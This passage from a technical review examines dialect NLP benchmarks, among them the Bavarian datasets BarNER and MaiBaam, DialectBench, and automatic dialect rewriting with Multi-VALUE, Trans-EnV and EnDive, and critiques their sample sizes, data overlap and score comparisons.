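| German news | 48.7 | 29.3 | 78.7 |
| German Wikipedia | 57.5 | 24.1 | 85.7 |
| German tweets about transport | 51.3 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| Bavarian Wikipedia | 72.9 | 35.3 | 71.6 |
| Bavarian tweets | 60.1 | 77.6 | 66.4 |
| All five corpora | 81.7 | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| All five, then the tested corpus again | 84.1 | 77.8 | 85.2 |

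A model fine-tuned on German Wikipedia scored 85.7 on German Wikipedia and 57.5 on Bavarian Wikipedia, a drop of 28 points. Fine-tuning on Bavarian Wikipedia instead recovered more than half of that drop, with only about a quarter as much text. Using all the corpora, including the German data, brought the Bavarian score close to the German one. Much of the original drop therefore came from a lack of labelled Bavarian examples.

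The results on tweets are harder to interpret. A model fine-tuned on Bavarian Wikipedia scored only 35.3 on Bavarian tweets, slightly less than one fine-tuned on German tweets about trains and roads, so training on the dialect was clearly not enough. Part of the reason is that the annotation rules count flag emojis and hashtags such as *#minga* as names, which a model can't learn from Wikipedia.

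How Peng and colleagues collected the tweets may also matter. They started from 17 people known to tweet in Bavarian and followed their contacts, ending up with 151 users. The most frequent names include *Gela*, *Michi* and *Gitte*, friends who greet one another. A model fine-tuned on these tweets may do well partly because it has learned the names of people in the group. If so, its score of 77.6 would overestimate how well it does on Bavarian tweets by other people.

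Other dialects have few datasets of this kind. Most of those that Peng and colleagues found cover Arabic dialects, including Egyptian, Palestinian, Algerian and Moroccan. One contains 19th-century court records in Estonian dialects.

### Labels from Wikipedia links

For many small varieties, the only labelled names come from WikiAnn, which Xiaoman Pan and colleagues produced automatically from Wikipedia links in 2017 for 282 languages. For example, the word *Deitschland* in a Bavarian article might link to the Bavarian page on Germany, which links to the English page. Databases list the subject of the English page as a place, so labelling *Deitschland* as a location requires no knowledge of Bavarian. Models trained on these labels then mark names that have no links.

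The results can only be as good as the links. Wikipedia editors usually link a name only the first time it occurs on a page, so a program has to guess the later mentions. A small Wikipedia also has fewer articles to link to. Developers have enough text in large languages to discard doubtful sentences, but doing so for a small variety may leave little text.

Peng and colleagues found that the Bavarian sentences in WikiAnn average about 5.3 tokens, compared with 21 for the Wikipedia sentences in BarNER, and that half of the WikiAnn sentences are just hyperlinks. If the whole sentence is *Deitschland*, a system that marks every word as a name finds the name and only has to guess its type. The same system would fail badly in running text, where most words are not names. A high score on WikiAnn is therefore weak evidence that a model can find names in Bavarian prose. A low score is also hard to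 interpret, since the model may be right where WikiAnn's automatic label is wrong.

### Why annotation is slow

Annotating MaiBaam took 165 hours, or about nine minutes per sentence. This excludes training, meetings, later corrections and time spent checking how other treebanks handled similar cases. Annotating BarNER took three students five months. For the first three months, they all annotated the same documents and compared the results.

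The lack of a fixed spelling is one reason. MaiBaam's particle tag is meant for just two words, "not" and the "to" before an infinitive. Universal Dependencies' *UD Bavarian MaiBaam* lists 19 forms with this tag, among them *ned*, *net*, *niat*, *nid* and *nit* for "not" and *z*, *za*, *zou* and *zua* for "to". To check every "not", an annotator has to think of all the ways people might have spelled it. Converting everything to one spelling first would make the work easier, but Blaschke and colleagues decided against this because any spelling they chose would favour some Bavarian dialects over others. When they later added the German equivalent of each word, they needed a special label for words that nobody could identify.

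Automatic tools save less time on dialect text than on standard text. In the documents where Blaschke and colleagues filled in tags in advance, they relied on the tools for only about 41% of the tokens.

Annotators also have to decide where words begin and end. Bavarian writers often run short words together, as in *wiera* ("how he"), where the *r* belongs to neither word and only makes the pair easier to pronounce. Blaschke, Kovačić and colleagues (2024), in *MaiBaam Annotation Guidelines*, split this into *wier* and *a*, and *im* ("in the") into *i* and *m*. The Swiss German treebank keeps fused words whole. A tagger therefore has to assign two tags to *im* in the Bavarian treebank but one in the Swiss German treebank, so its accuracies on the two are not directly comparable. For this reason, Blaschke and colleagues planned to release a script that undoes the splits.

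Annotation guidelines for the standard language don't cover everything in the dialect. The German rules have no entry for "do" as an auxiliary verb, for the doubled article in *a rechd a sauwas Wossa*, or for conjunctions with personal endings. The German treebanks are also inconsistent with each other, for example on whether a hyphenated compound is one word. Blaschke and colleagues wrote more than 25 pages of rules, many of which were needed before anyone could annotate consistently.

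Few people both speak a given dialect and know how to annotate grammar. Only one of BarNER's three annotators was a native speaker of Bavarian. Peng and colleagues note that even a native speaker of Central Bavarian might recognise that a tweet is in another dialect but be unable to tell whether it is North Bavarian or East Franconian, a neighbouring dialect outside the Bavarian group.

Licences rule out much of the text that dialect speakers write. Blaschke and colleagues used only sources that anyone may adapt and share, which helps explain why so much of MaiBaam comes from Wikipedia. The annotations in BarNER are public only as far as licences permit, and Twitter, now X, has made tweets harder for researchers to obtain. Peng and colleagues can no longer get its location data, so they can't determine which dialect most of the users in their data write. From a small sample, they think it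 is mostly Central Bavarian.

### The same sentences in several datasets

Because usable text is scarce, researchers reuse the same sources, and the sources of Bavarian text overlap. One widely reused source is xSID, a set of commands to a digital assistant, such as "Delete all alarms". It has 300 English sentences for development and 500 for testing, which translators have put into South Tyrolean, Upper Bavarian, Bernese Swiss German, Neapolitan and eight Norwegian dialects. Krückl, Blaschke and Plank (2025) added a Munich dialect version in *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks*.

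| Source | Where it turns up |
|---|---|
| xSID commands in South Tyrolean and Upper Bavarian | Tests of command recognition; MaiBaam |
| Queries that Bavarian speakers made up themselves | Another test of command recognition; MaiBaam |
| Bavarian Wikipedia | MaiBaam; BarNER; WikiAnn; the pretraining text of mBERT |
| Cairo sentences, 20 examples for illustrating grammar | MaiBaam; treebanks for Luxembourgish, Old English and other languages |

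Small datasets can also help with tasks they were not labelled for. Krückl and colleagues first trained a model on BarNER and some Bavarian Wikipedia text, then trained it on English examples to recognise commands. Averaged over three Bavarian test sets, it identified the purpose of 78.6% of the commands, compared with 73.5% without the Bavarian training. Its F1 for the details of a command, such as the time of an alarm, rose from 45.3 to 53.7.

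But reuse can also put test sentences into the training data. MaiBaam's Upper Bavarian commands come from xSID's test portion, and its documentation includes a warning about this. A model trained on all of MaiBaam and tested on Upper Bavarian xSID would be tested partly on sentences it was trained on. Results on the other versions of xSID would be affected too, since they are translations of the same English sentences. Krückl and colleagues avoided this by removing the xSID sentences from MaiBaam, which left 975 of the 1,070 sentences. They don't mention removing the queries that speakers made up, although they used a set of these as an additional test. Some of that test may therefore overlap with the training data, though MaiBaam only adds grammatical labels to these queries, not the answers to the test.

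Overlap can also make results on different datasets less independent than they appear. If mBERT does well on both MaiBaam and WikiAnn, its pretraining on the Bavarian Wikipedia could explain both scores. Collections of existing datasets, such as DIALECTBENCH, have the same problem.

### What small test sets can measure

Blaschke and colleagues used all of MaiBaam for testing, so they had no tagger trained on Bavarian to compare with the others. The 80% accuracy therefore reflects both the taggers' lack of labelled Bavarian training examples and any inherent difficulty in tagging Bavarian. BarNER is large enough to separate these effects for named-entity recognition, where the lack of examples mattered a great deal. It may also matter for tagging, but MaiBaam is too small to both train and test a tagger properly.

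Differences in genre make it hard to compare results between places. MaiBaam's Central Bavarian sentences from Upper Bavaria average 8 tokens, and those from Vienna average 19. The treebank's assistant commands are about as short as the Upper Bavarian sentences, and the sentences in its Wikipedia articles are about as long as the Viennese ones. If a tagger did better on sentences from one place than the other, the cause could be the dialect or the genre.

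Krückl and colleagues' tests on Upper Bavarian sentences suggest that the source of the sentences can have a large effect on results. Accuracy in recognising the purpose of a command was 77.7% on xSID, 60.8% on queries that speakers had made up, and 55.2% on translations from another English collection. The same person translated xSID and the other collection, so neither the region nor the translator can explain the gap of more than 22 points between those two. The more likely explanation is that the other collection differs more from the English commands on which the models were trained.

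Then there is chance. If a tagger is right about 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error for the difference between its accuracies on North and South Bavarian is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 833 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 995) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points. A smaller difference could easily be due to which sentences happened to be in the treebank. The formula also treats every word as a separate trial. In reality errors cluster, because one writer's unusual spelling of a common word can cause the same mistake many times, so the true margin is wider.

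BarNER's test portions are also small, at about 7,000 tokens each. If names are as frequent there as in the training portions, that is roughly 300 names from Wikipedia and 160 from tweets. For a system that finds three-quarters of them, the margin of error is about 5 points on Wikipedia and 7 on tweets. Fine-tuning on all five corpora gained 9 points on Wikipedia, which is probably a real improvement, and 0.6 on tweets, which could well be chance.

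A moderately larger treebank would help. Each dialect group would need about 3,100 tokens for a difference of two points to exceed the margin of error, and only Central Bavarian has that many. The other four groups would need about 8,600 more tokens in total, which would take about 95 hours to annotate at MaiBaam's pace. It may be harder to find enough text of the same genre from each region, with a known dialect and a licence that allows publication.

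## What pooled dialect benchmarks can compare

Annotating treebanks of MaiBaam's size for 51 varieties would take about 8,400 hours at MaiBaam's pace. Pooled benchmarks avoid this work by combining existing datasets. DialectBench (2024) does this for 281 varieties. Faisal and colleagues note that previous benchmarks covered either several tasks in one group of dialects or one task across many groups. DialectBench includes ten tasks and 40 groups, more than any new collection could realistically cover. But most of its datasets were never meant to be compared with one another.

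### How DialectBench was assembled

Faisal and colleagues searched online repositories and ten years of papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics. They chose languages that have at least one variety with plenty of data. They grouped the varieties into clusters using Glottolog, a database that arranges languages in family trees. Hindi and Fiji Hindi, for example, belong to one cluster because both descend from Hindustani. Within each cluster, they measured gaps against the variety with the most data, which is usually also the one with the most speakers.

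The tests used mBERT and XLM-R for every task except translation, which used two sizes of NLLB, a translation model from Meta. For two tasks, they also included Mistral 7B, a 2023 language model, prompted with a few worked examples in English. All these models predate 2024, so the scores don't show how newer models perform.

Faisal and colleagues chose fine-tuning data based on what was available. For tagging and parsing, they fine-tuned models on the tested variety if it had training data. For recognizing names and classifying topics, they usually used data from a better-resourced related variety, and for answering questions, they used a mixture of standard languages. For most tasks, they also tested models fine-tuned only on English.

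The table gives the best score any model reached under any kind of training. The score is the share of words linked to the right word for parsing, BLEU for translation, and F1 for most other tasks.

| Task | Clusters | Varieties | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 17 | 51 | 72.1 | Norwegian Bokmål, 98.7 | Mbyá Guaraní (Brazil), 1.9 |
| Named-entity recognition | 27 | 85 | 70.1 | Romanian, 94.2 | Jamaican Creole, 0.0 |
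| Dependency parsing | 16 | 40 | 64.3 | Brazilian Portuguese, 94.4 | Mbyá Guaraní (Brazil), 9.0 |
| Natural language inference | 15 | 38 | 64.2 | English, 83.4 | Southern Sotho, 34.6 |
| Topic classification | 15 | 38 | 77.7 | Chinese in traditional characters, 89.8 | Central Kurdish, 19.4 |
| Dialect identification | 6 | 49 | 67.0 | Mandarin (Taiwan), 98.6 | Portuguese, 17.4 |
| Sentiment | 1 | 9 | 80.3 | Tunisian Arabic, 94.6 | South Levantine Arabic, 58.9 |
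| Multiple-choice reading | 4 | 11 | 40.9 | English, 53.4 | Southern Sotho, 29.0 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 5 | 24 | 74.2 | Saudi Arabic, 77.9 | Tanzanian Swahili, 63.5 |
| Translation, single dialects | 12 | 73 | 25.2 | Riyadh Arabic, 43.1 | Sakha, 2.5 |
| Translation, regions | 2 | 41 | 33.0 | Swiss German of Uri, 44.1 | Dialects of Sardinia, 13.0 |

The rows contain 459 results, about one-sixth of the 2,810 there would be if all 281 varieties were tested on all ten tasks. A typical variety therefore appears in only one or two tasks, and each task's average covers a largely different set of varieties.

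### The lowest scores

The lowest scores in tagging and named-entity recognition probably reflect problems with the data, not the varieties. Jamaican Creole scored zero because its test set has no examples. Mbyá Guaraní is an indigenous language of Brazil and Paraguay. According to Universal Dependencies' *UD Mbya Guarani Dooley*, the public version of the Brazilian treebank contains the tags but, for copyright reasons, not the words. Users have to obtain the text separately and merge it with the tags. Faisal and colleagues don't mention doing this, and if they didn't, the taggers had almost no text as input.

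The best model's F1 was 1.9, a score low enough to suggest that something went wrong. The treebank uses 16 tags, so the most common one must cover at least 6% of the words, and a program that always chose it would be at least 6% accurate.

Without these two results, the lowest scores are 10.3 for Old Guarani in tagging and 29.7 for Northern Sotho in named-entity recognition. Both scores are still very poor, but they come from models fine-tuned on English, and neither variety is a dialect of a language with plenty of training data.

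### Training that differs between varieties

Of the 51 varieties in the tagging test, 23 had labelled training data of their own. Their best scores average 92.2, while the other 28 average 55.6. With English training alone, the same 23 average 72.3, so more than half of the 37-point difference comes from labelled data. Much of the rest may come from pretraining, since varieties with labelled data also tend to have more raw text.

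The same problem affects question answering. XLM-R scored 31.9 on Seoul Korean after fine-tuning, while Mistral 7B scored 65.8 with a few examples in its prompt. The summary uses Mistral's score for Korean and mBERT's for most other varieties, so a comparison of Korean with Arabic is partly a comparison of two models.

The training language can even reverse a dialect gap. After learning to recognise names in English, mBERT scored 81.3 on Fiji Hindi and 65.7 on Hindi, a gap of −23.6%. After training on Hindi, it scored 74.3 and 88.1 on the same test sentences, a gap of +15.7%. Faisal and colleagues attribute the first result to writing systems, since Fiji Hindi uses the Latin alphabet, as English does, and Hindi uses Devanagari.

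### Training runs that failed

Some of the largest gaps come from models that failed to learn the task. One parsing test uses transcripts of spoken Nynorsk, though the benchmark lists them as written. XLM-R scored 56.08 on this test after training on English, but only 8.25 after training on Nynorsk transcripts. mBERT scored 78.39 after training on the same transcripts. XLM-R tagged the same variety with an F1 of 95.72, so it could process the text.

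Faisal and colleagues chose training settings that worked for English and reused them for the other varieties. They suspect this is why XLM-R did not always learn properly. In six of 20 cases, its parsing score fell after training on the tested variety. For Standard Arabic, it dropped from 55.9 to 2.5.

mBERT had failures too, and the published gaps for parsing, tagging and names are based on its scores. The parsing gap in the Arabic cluster is 93.8% because mBERT scored 88.5 on Standard Arabic and 5.5 on North African Arabic. XLM-R scored 54.7 on the latter, which would reduce the gap to about 38%. In named-entity recognition, the Sorbian outlier described earlier pulls the average gap after training within clusters down to −28.6%. Recalculated from the individual scores, the average without Sorbian is about +25%.

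These failures affect one of Faisal and colleagues' main conclusions, that gaps within clusters are generally larger when models have training data closer to the tested variety than English is. In their summary, this holds for parsing and, if the minus sign is ignored, for names, but not for tagging or topic classification.

Much of this can be checked with mBERT's published scores. The last two columns below compare the same varieties under both kinds of training. For parsing, they leave out the Arabic and Chinese clusters, where a run evidently failed. For named-entity recognition, they leave out Sorbian, Kurdish, Punjabi and Mari, where mBERT did worse on the reference variety after the extra training, and English and Norwegian, where the table shows no difference between the two kinds of training.

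| Task | Extra training data | Published gap, English only | Published gap, extra data | Recalculated gap, English only | Recalculated gap, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | From each variety | 6.7% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 5.3% |
| Parsing | From each variety | 15.7% | 26.4% | 15.4% | 6.6% |
| Names | Mostly from a better-resourced relative | 22.3% | −28.6% | 17.1% | 26.0% |

The gap shrinks by more than half in tagging and parsing, where every variety has its own training data. It grows in named-entity recognition, where most models were trained on a related variety, often the reference variety. This is expected, since training on a standard language should help that language most. The comparison is rough, with only six clusters for parsing, nine for tagging and 16 for named-entity recognition, but it suggests that failed training caused the published increase in the parsing gap.

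### Different kinds of text

Two of DialectBench's Italian "varieties" are essays (school or formal) and tweets. A parser trained on English scored 76.8 on the essays and 61.9 on the tweets, a relative gap of 19.5%. After training on each kind of Italian text, the parser scored 86.3 on essays and 85.8 on tweets. The original gap is mainly one of genre, yet it is nearly as large as the gap between English and Singapore English (23.7%, calculated the same way), which looks like a dialect gap.

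As in MaiBaam, genre usually varies along with dialect. *DialectLLM* (2026), which generates dialogues in dialects of English, notes that naturally occurring collections also differ in topic, setting and their authors' backgrounds. The two Mbyá Guaraní treebanks differ in both genre and size. The Brazilian one has 1,046 sentences from stories by two people. The Paraguayan one has only 98 sentences, and Universal Dependencies' *UD Mbya Guarani Thomas* describes it as nonfiction. Even if both treebanks had included the words of their sentences, a difference in scores couldn't have been attributed to the country each came from.

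The question-answering data may instead contain too little dialect. Speakers from different places read the same questions aloud, and a speech recogniser turned the recordings into text. The questions are comparable as a result, but they probably contain few words or constructions from the speakers' dialects. Faisal and colleagues say that the scores mainly reflect robustness to accents and transcription noise. The best scores for the seven Arabic varieties lie between 76.5 and 77.9, but this is weak evidence that the models understand Arabic dialects equally well.

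For natural language inference, Faisal and colleagues used NLLB to translate an English test into the other varieties. The best score in Southern Sotho was 34.6, barely above the 33.3 expected from guessing. We can't tell from the score whether the model could not handle Southern Sotho or the translations were bad.

### Size and labels

More than 30 of the 85 test sets for named-entity recognition have only 100 sentences, while those for large languages have 10,000. After training on German, mBERT scored 84.8 on Alemannic and 76.4 on Bavarian, with 100 sentences each. If every sentence has about one name, as the very short WikiAnn sentences may, and F1 behaves roughly like a simple share of right answers, the margin of error for the difference is

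1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 100) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points. The 8.5-point difference could therefore be chance, even before considering the quality of WikiAnn's automatic labels.

The amount of training data also matters, but there is no simple way to correct for it. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) examined translation and speech recognition in several languages. The size of a dataset and how it was built significantly affected the results, but the effects differed between models and languages.

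The datasets also differ in their labels. Most of the name data label people, places and organisations, but the Norwegian data use a different label for places and add a fourth type for other names. Faisal and colleagues did not change these labels. The table gives mBERT exactly the same scores on Norwegian after training on English as after training on Norwegian. A model trained on the three English labels could not have produced the labels found only in the Norwegian data, so the "English" scores are almost certainly copies of the scores from training on Norwegian.

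The sentiment scores for nine Arabic varieties come from eight datasets with different labels and subjects. Some datasets have only positive and negative labels, while others add a neutral one, which makes the task harder. Their subjects range from Saudi banks to Lebanese businesses. The best accuracy was 94.6% for Tunisian Arabic and 58.9% for South Levantine, but this doesn't mean that South Levantine is harder for models. Mistral scored 0.0 on the South Levantine data, which is worse than guessing, probably because its answers didn't match the labels in the test.

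### Dialects and separate languages

DialectBench calls every member of a cluster a "variety", which avoids having to decide what counts as a language. But this makes the average gap hard to interpret. The Finnish cluster contains Estonian, and the Chinese cluster contains Cantonese, Hakka and Classical Chinese. Other clusters contain Old French and Simple English, a controlled form of English. mBERT scored higher at finding names in Simple English than in ordinary English (89.1 versus 84.2). Umbrian, spoken in ancient Italy, has a cluster to itself.

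An average that includes Old French is a poor measure of how well a German tagger handles Bavarian. Faisal and colleagues acknowledge that varieties within a cluster are not equally close, and that they didn't use a numerical measure of distance to choose the clusters.

The reference variety also changes between tasks. In the High German cluster, it is Standard German for tagging, Luxembourgish for topic classification and Central Bavarian for one of the translation tests. A small gap in tagging and a large gap in topic classification would therefore be measured from different varieties.

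### Comparisons that still work

Some parts of DialectBench allow fairer comparisons. The six Finnish dialect datasets come from one collection and went through the same label conversion. With English training data, XLM-R's tagging scores on them ranged from 61.7 in the south-western transition area to 70.1 in the Tavastian dialects. The texts may still differ between regions, but this comparison avoids most of the problems above.

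The topic-classification data allow a closer comparison between varieties, because the sentences in all of them are translations of the same English sentences. Standard Arabic's best score is 86.7, and the other eight Arabic varieties range from 79.1 for Moroccan to 87.4 for Najdi, from central Saudi Arabia. In tagging, where the texts come from several sources, scores in the Arabic cluster range from 43.8 to 96.1. Part of the reason for the wider range in tagging is that topics are easier to recognise from a few familiar words. Different texts, labels and training data probably explain much of the rest.

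Faisal and colleagues say that a fair comparison across the whole benchmark would require parallel texts and similar varieties in every task, and that such data were not available in 2024. Newer collections provide some of this for particular languages. Tran and colleagues' collection has 2,400 Vietnamese dialect items based on 400 standard Vietnamese originals, with the same answers, but it does not include tagging or named-entity recognition.

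A pooled benchmark can still help researchers decide where such data are most needed. It can also reveal problems that are hard to see in a single dataset, such as a model that fails to train on many small varieties. Imprecise scores matter less for these uses, as long as researchers check the individual results before drawing conclusions about a dialect.

### How later work has used it

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) adapted three open language models to Australian, Indian and Northern British English. One of their tests was DialectBench's English identification task, in which a model labels a text as British, American or simply English. The task has no label for Australian or Indian English, so they treat the scores for those two as a measure of general sensitivity to dialect.

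Qwen3-8B scored 71.5 when trained on examples converted into Indian English, 67.1 for Australian English and 63.9 for Northern British English. The same three versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.8, 68.0 and 50.6. Northern British is the only one of these target dialects with a related label in the test, yet both models scored lowest when trained on it. A higher score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned its target dialect. Painter and colleagues used another benchmark to test British, Indian and Australian English specifically.

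DialectBench has also been cited, together with two English benchmarks, as evidence that models do worse on dialects across 281 varieties. The general conclusion is reasonable, but DialectBench doesn't measure a gap from the standard language for all 281. Its regional translation test, for instance, covers 41 groups of Swiss German and Italian dialects and measures their gaps from the dialects of Zurich and Umbria rather than from a standard language.

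## Tests made by rewriting standard text automatically

Pooled benchmarks such as DialectBench usually compare dialects on different texts. A program can avoid this by rewriting a labelled standard English test in a dialect. If the rewriting keeps the meaning, the original answers still apply, so nobody has to label the new version. The same program can produce fifty dialect versions of one test, which would cost far too much with human translators.

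This approach depends on how well the program rewrites the text. The program can produce sentences that no speaker of the dialect would write, or change the meaning so that the original answer is no longer right. In either case, a model may lose points for reasons that have little to do with the dialect.

### From an atlas to a rewritten sentence

Multi-VALUE, which Ziems and colleagues released in 2022, rewrites text with rules. The rules come from eWAVE, the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, in which 87 linguists recorded how common each of 235 grammatical features is in 75 varieties. An earlier system, VALUE, had 11 rules for African American English. Multi-VALUE has 189 rules and covers 50 varieties, including at least 80% of the recorded features of each. The rules can't produce some features because the original text lacks the necessary information. For example, a program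 can't choose between separate pronouns for groups of two and three people if the group's size isn't in the sentence.

To rewrite a sentence, the program goes through the features of the chosen dialect. The atlas's rating determines how often it applies each one.

| Rating in eWAVE | Chance that the program applies the feature |
|---|---|
| Pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| Neither pervasive nor rare | 60% |
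| Rare | 30% |
| Absent, or no information | 0% |

A rule also needs a sentence with the right structure, which the program finds with an automatic tagger and parser. One rule produces the "give" passive of colloquial Singapore English. With "John was scolded by his boss", it works like this:

1. Find a passive verb ("scolded") that has a subject ("John") and an agent after "by" ("his boss").
2. Keep the subject and put "give" after it.
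3. Add the agent.
4. Add the verb in its base form.

The result is "John give his boss scold". The atlas rates this construction as pervasive or obligatory in Singapore English, so the program changes every passive of this kind. This is a simplification, because a construction can be pervasive, meaning that people all over Singapore use it, without being obligatory.

Most rules preserve meaning, but a few can remove information that a test depends on. One rule, for varieties that use "he" for women as well as men, changes "she" to "he" in "Susan is a nurse but she does not like to put drips on patients". In a test of whom the pronoun refers to, its gender is then no longer a clue. Another rule shortens "one of the most radical students" to "one of the radical students", which is a weaker claim.

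### What speakers checked

Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 annotators online and used a short quiz to confirm that each spoke the dialect they had named. The annotators compared about 19,000 standard sentences with rewritten versions and marked any change that sounded wrong in their own dialect. From these marks, the researchers calculated accuracy for the 92 rules that had at least five examples. Of these, 74 were right more than 95% of the time, 16 were right between 85% and 95% of the time, and two were right less than 85% of the time.

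The annotators included 29 speakers of Chicano English, 11 of Indian English and only one of urban African American English. None spoke Singapore English, and the "give" rule has no accuracy figure.

Accuracy was much lower for whole questions than for single rules. The researchers ran the rules over 7,983 questions from CoQA, the test they also used to measure BERT's losses. The rules altered 1,726 questions for Chicano English and 6,825 for Indian English. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the altered questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English. A question is right only if every change in it is right, and Indian English has more features to apply. If each question had three changes, each right 87% of the time, about 66% of the questions would be entirely right.

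These figures also come from a fairly lenient test. The annotators judged whether they could say a sentence, not whether they were likely to phrase it that way. They didn't check whether the original answer was still correct.

For Chicano and Indian English, the speakers then corrected the faulty questions by rephrasing them or leaving out the bad changes. The table compares F1 scores on the automatic and corrected versions for models that Ziems and colleagues trained only on standard English. A dash means no corrected version exists.

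| Questions in | BERT, automatic | BERT, corrected | RoBERTa, automatic | RoBERTa, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 77.2 | – | 81.8 | – |
| Chicano English | 76.6 | 76.7 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| Appalachian English | 74.4 | – | 79.1 | – |
| Urban African American English | 71.2 | – | 76.6 | – |
| Indian English | 70.8 | 72.3 | 76.1 | 77.7 |
| Singapore English | 61.5 | – | 68.8 | – |

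### Do the synthetic scores predict real ones?

Ziems and colleagues conclude from the small differences between the automatic and corrected scores that Multi-VALUE can measure dialect performance reliably. They say the Indian English test slightly overestimates the drop. The overestimate is small in points but not as a share of the drop. BERT lost 6.4 points on the automatic questions and 4.9 on the corrected ones, so the automatic test overstated the loss by about 30%. RoBERTa lost 5.7 and 4.1 points, an overstatement of about 40%.

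The Chicano results agree better, but they could hardly have differed much, because the rules changed only 21.6% of the Chicano questions. If BERT's 0.6-point drop came entirely from the changed questions, it would amount to a drop of 2.8 points on those questions.

A more serious problem is that the speakers produced the corrected questions by editing the automatic ones where they sounded wrong. They kept any wording they found acceptable, even if they would have asked the question in a completely different way. They didn't see the questions that the rules had left unchanged, so they couldn't add features that the program had missed. The comparison therefore shows that ungrammatical output from the rules accounts for a modest part of the measured loss, but it can't show how a model would do on questions that Indian English speakers wrote themselves.

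The rules also leave out vocabulary, because Ziems and colleagues found no systematic way to describe it. The researchers suggest that models should do at least as well on real dialect text as on the synthetic text, since the program may use more dialect features than people do. That is plausible for grammar, but local words and spellings could make real questions harder in ways the synthetic test doesn't measure, so the synthetic score isn't a safe lower limit.

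Singapore English had by far the largest drop in performance, and its rewriting rules were checked the least. After examining a sample of 30 errors, Ziems and colleagues suspect that two frequent changes contributed to the drop, missing prepositions and the use of "one" to mark a relative clause, as in "The cake John buy one always very nice to eat". Speakers of Indian English accepted the preposition rule 99.7% of the time, but no speaker of either dialect judged the rule for "one". BERT's 15.7-point loss may reflect a real weakness with Singapore English, an unrealistic density of dialect features in the rewritten text, or both. Without a test by speakers from Singapore, there is no way to tell how much each contributes.

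### Using a language model to do the rewriting

Hand-written rules are slow to develop and easily go wrong in complicated sentences. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) kept the atlas but used language models to do the rewriting. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote instructions for checking whether the feature fits the sentence and then applying it. A second model, Gemma 2, applied the features one at a time in random order. After each change, a third model, Llama 3.3, compared the new sentence with the original and rejected it if the meaning had changed.

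Lee and colleagues rewrote six tests in 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learner English, and ran up to seven models from 2024 and 2025 on each. Averaged over the dialects, scores fell by at most 3.4 points on five of the tests and by 8.8 to 12.4 points on the sixth, WinoGrande. However, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79.4 on the standard version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a text, and at least 84.3 in every dialect. It seems unlikely that all 18 dialects made the test easier, so something probably went wrong in the standard run.

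In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. The answer often depends on a single small clue, so rewriting can easily damage an item. In a check of 200 accepted and 200 rejected rewrites, the meaning checker had a precision of 83.6%, so about one in six of the rewrites it accepted had changed the meaning. It was also instructed to ignore grammar and missing prepositions. One published example, in learner English, turns "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" into "Joe has twice many car Robert".

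The scores in learner English suggest that many items no longer had a clear answer. On WinoGrande, the models averaged between 37% and 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two words. The prompt allowed them to reply "none of the above", and they may often have done so.

Three people with academic English checked 150 rewritten sentences and found 88% of them valid, based on whether the models had followed the instructions and kept the meaning. Nobody asked speakers of the 18 dialects whether the sentences sounded right.

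### A link between distance and loss that is partly built in

Lee and colleagues found that models perform worse on dialects that are further from American English, and concluded that models are strongly biased towards the standard. To measure distance, they represented each dialect by its 235 eWAVE ratings, compressed the ratings, and calculated how far each dialect was from colloquial American English.

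The program applied every feature that eWAVE gives the highest rating in a dialect, so it made more changes for dialects with many such features. The table shows the average number of changes per WinoGrande item and the accuracy of o4-mini for some of the dialects.

| Dialect | Changes per item | Share of items changed | o4-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 0 | 0% | 85.6% |
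| Southeast of England | 0.30 | 25.7% | 85.4% |
| North of England | 1.05 | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Scottish English | 2.05 | 97.8% | 80.0% |
| Welsh English | 3.01 | 98.7% | 68.9% |
| Irish English | 4.53 | 100.0% | 64.8% |
| Bahamian English | 6.22 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| Newfoundland English | 7.63 | 99.9% | 66.7% |

OpenAI's o4-mini looks almost perfectly robust to the English of Southeast England, but three-quarters of the test items in that dialect are word for word the same as the originals. Across all 18 dialects, the rank correlation between the number of changes and o4-mini's loss is about 0.80. This pattern would appear even if the model handled every dialect equally well, provided each change had a certain chance of damaging an item.

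Lee and colleagues suggest instead that models do worse on dialects with fewer speakers and less text. That may also be true, but the number of changes the program made to the text is a simpler explanation for much of the difference. It doesn't explain all of it, because the program made fewer changes for Irish English than for Bahamian English, yet scores fell eight points more for Irish English. Some features must lower scores more than others, either because models handle them less well or because the program applies them badly.

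A study could separate these effects by making the same number of harmless changes to the standard text, such as replacing words with synonyms, and subtracting the resulting loss from the loss on each dialect. If the remaining loss were still larger for distant dialects, that would be much stronger evidence that distance itself has an effect.

### Filtering for difficult items

Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) built *EnDive* by giving GPT-4o three example sentences from eWAVE for each dialect and asking it to rewrite items from 12 tests in African American, Indian, Jamaican, Chicano and Singapore English. Native speakers gave a sample of 120 items average ratings between 6.0 and 6.6 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality. Language models also rated these rewrites above Multi-VALUE's in most comparisons, though one of the judges was GPT-4o, which had written the EnDive versions.

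To make the benchmark harder, the team then removed every rewritten item that was too similar to the standard version, with a BLEU score above 0.7. For the logic test FOLIO, this removed 70% of the Indian English items but only 2% of the Singapore English ones. The remaining Indian English items test a strongly marked form of the dialect. If educated Indian English is often close to the American standard, the removed items may have been the most realistic ones.

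The filter also makes the comparison with standard English doubtful. It left only 26 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test, in African American English. DeepSeek-V3 scored 92.31% on them, which is 24 out of 26. Its published score on the standard version is 94.10%, and no whole number of correct answers out of 26 gives that figure. Unless the standard score is an average over several runs, it must come from a different set of problems.

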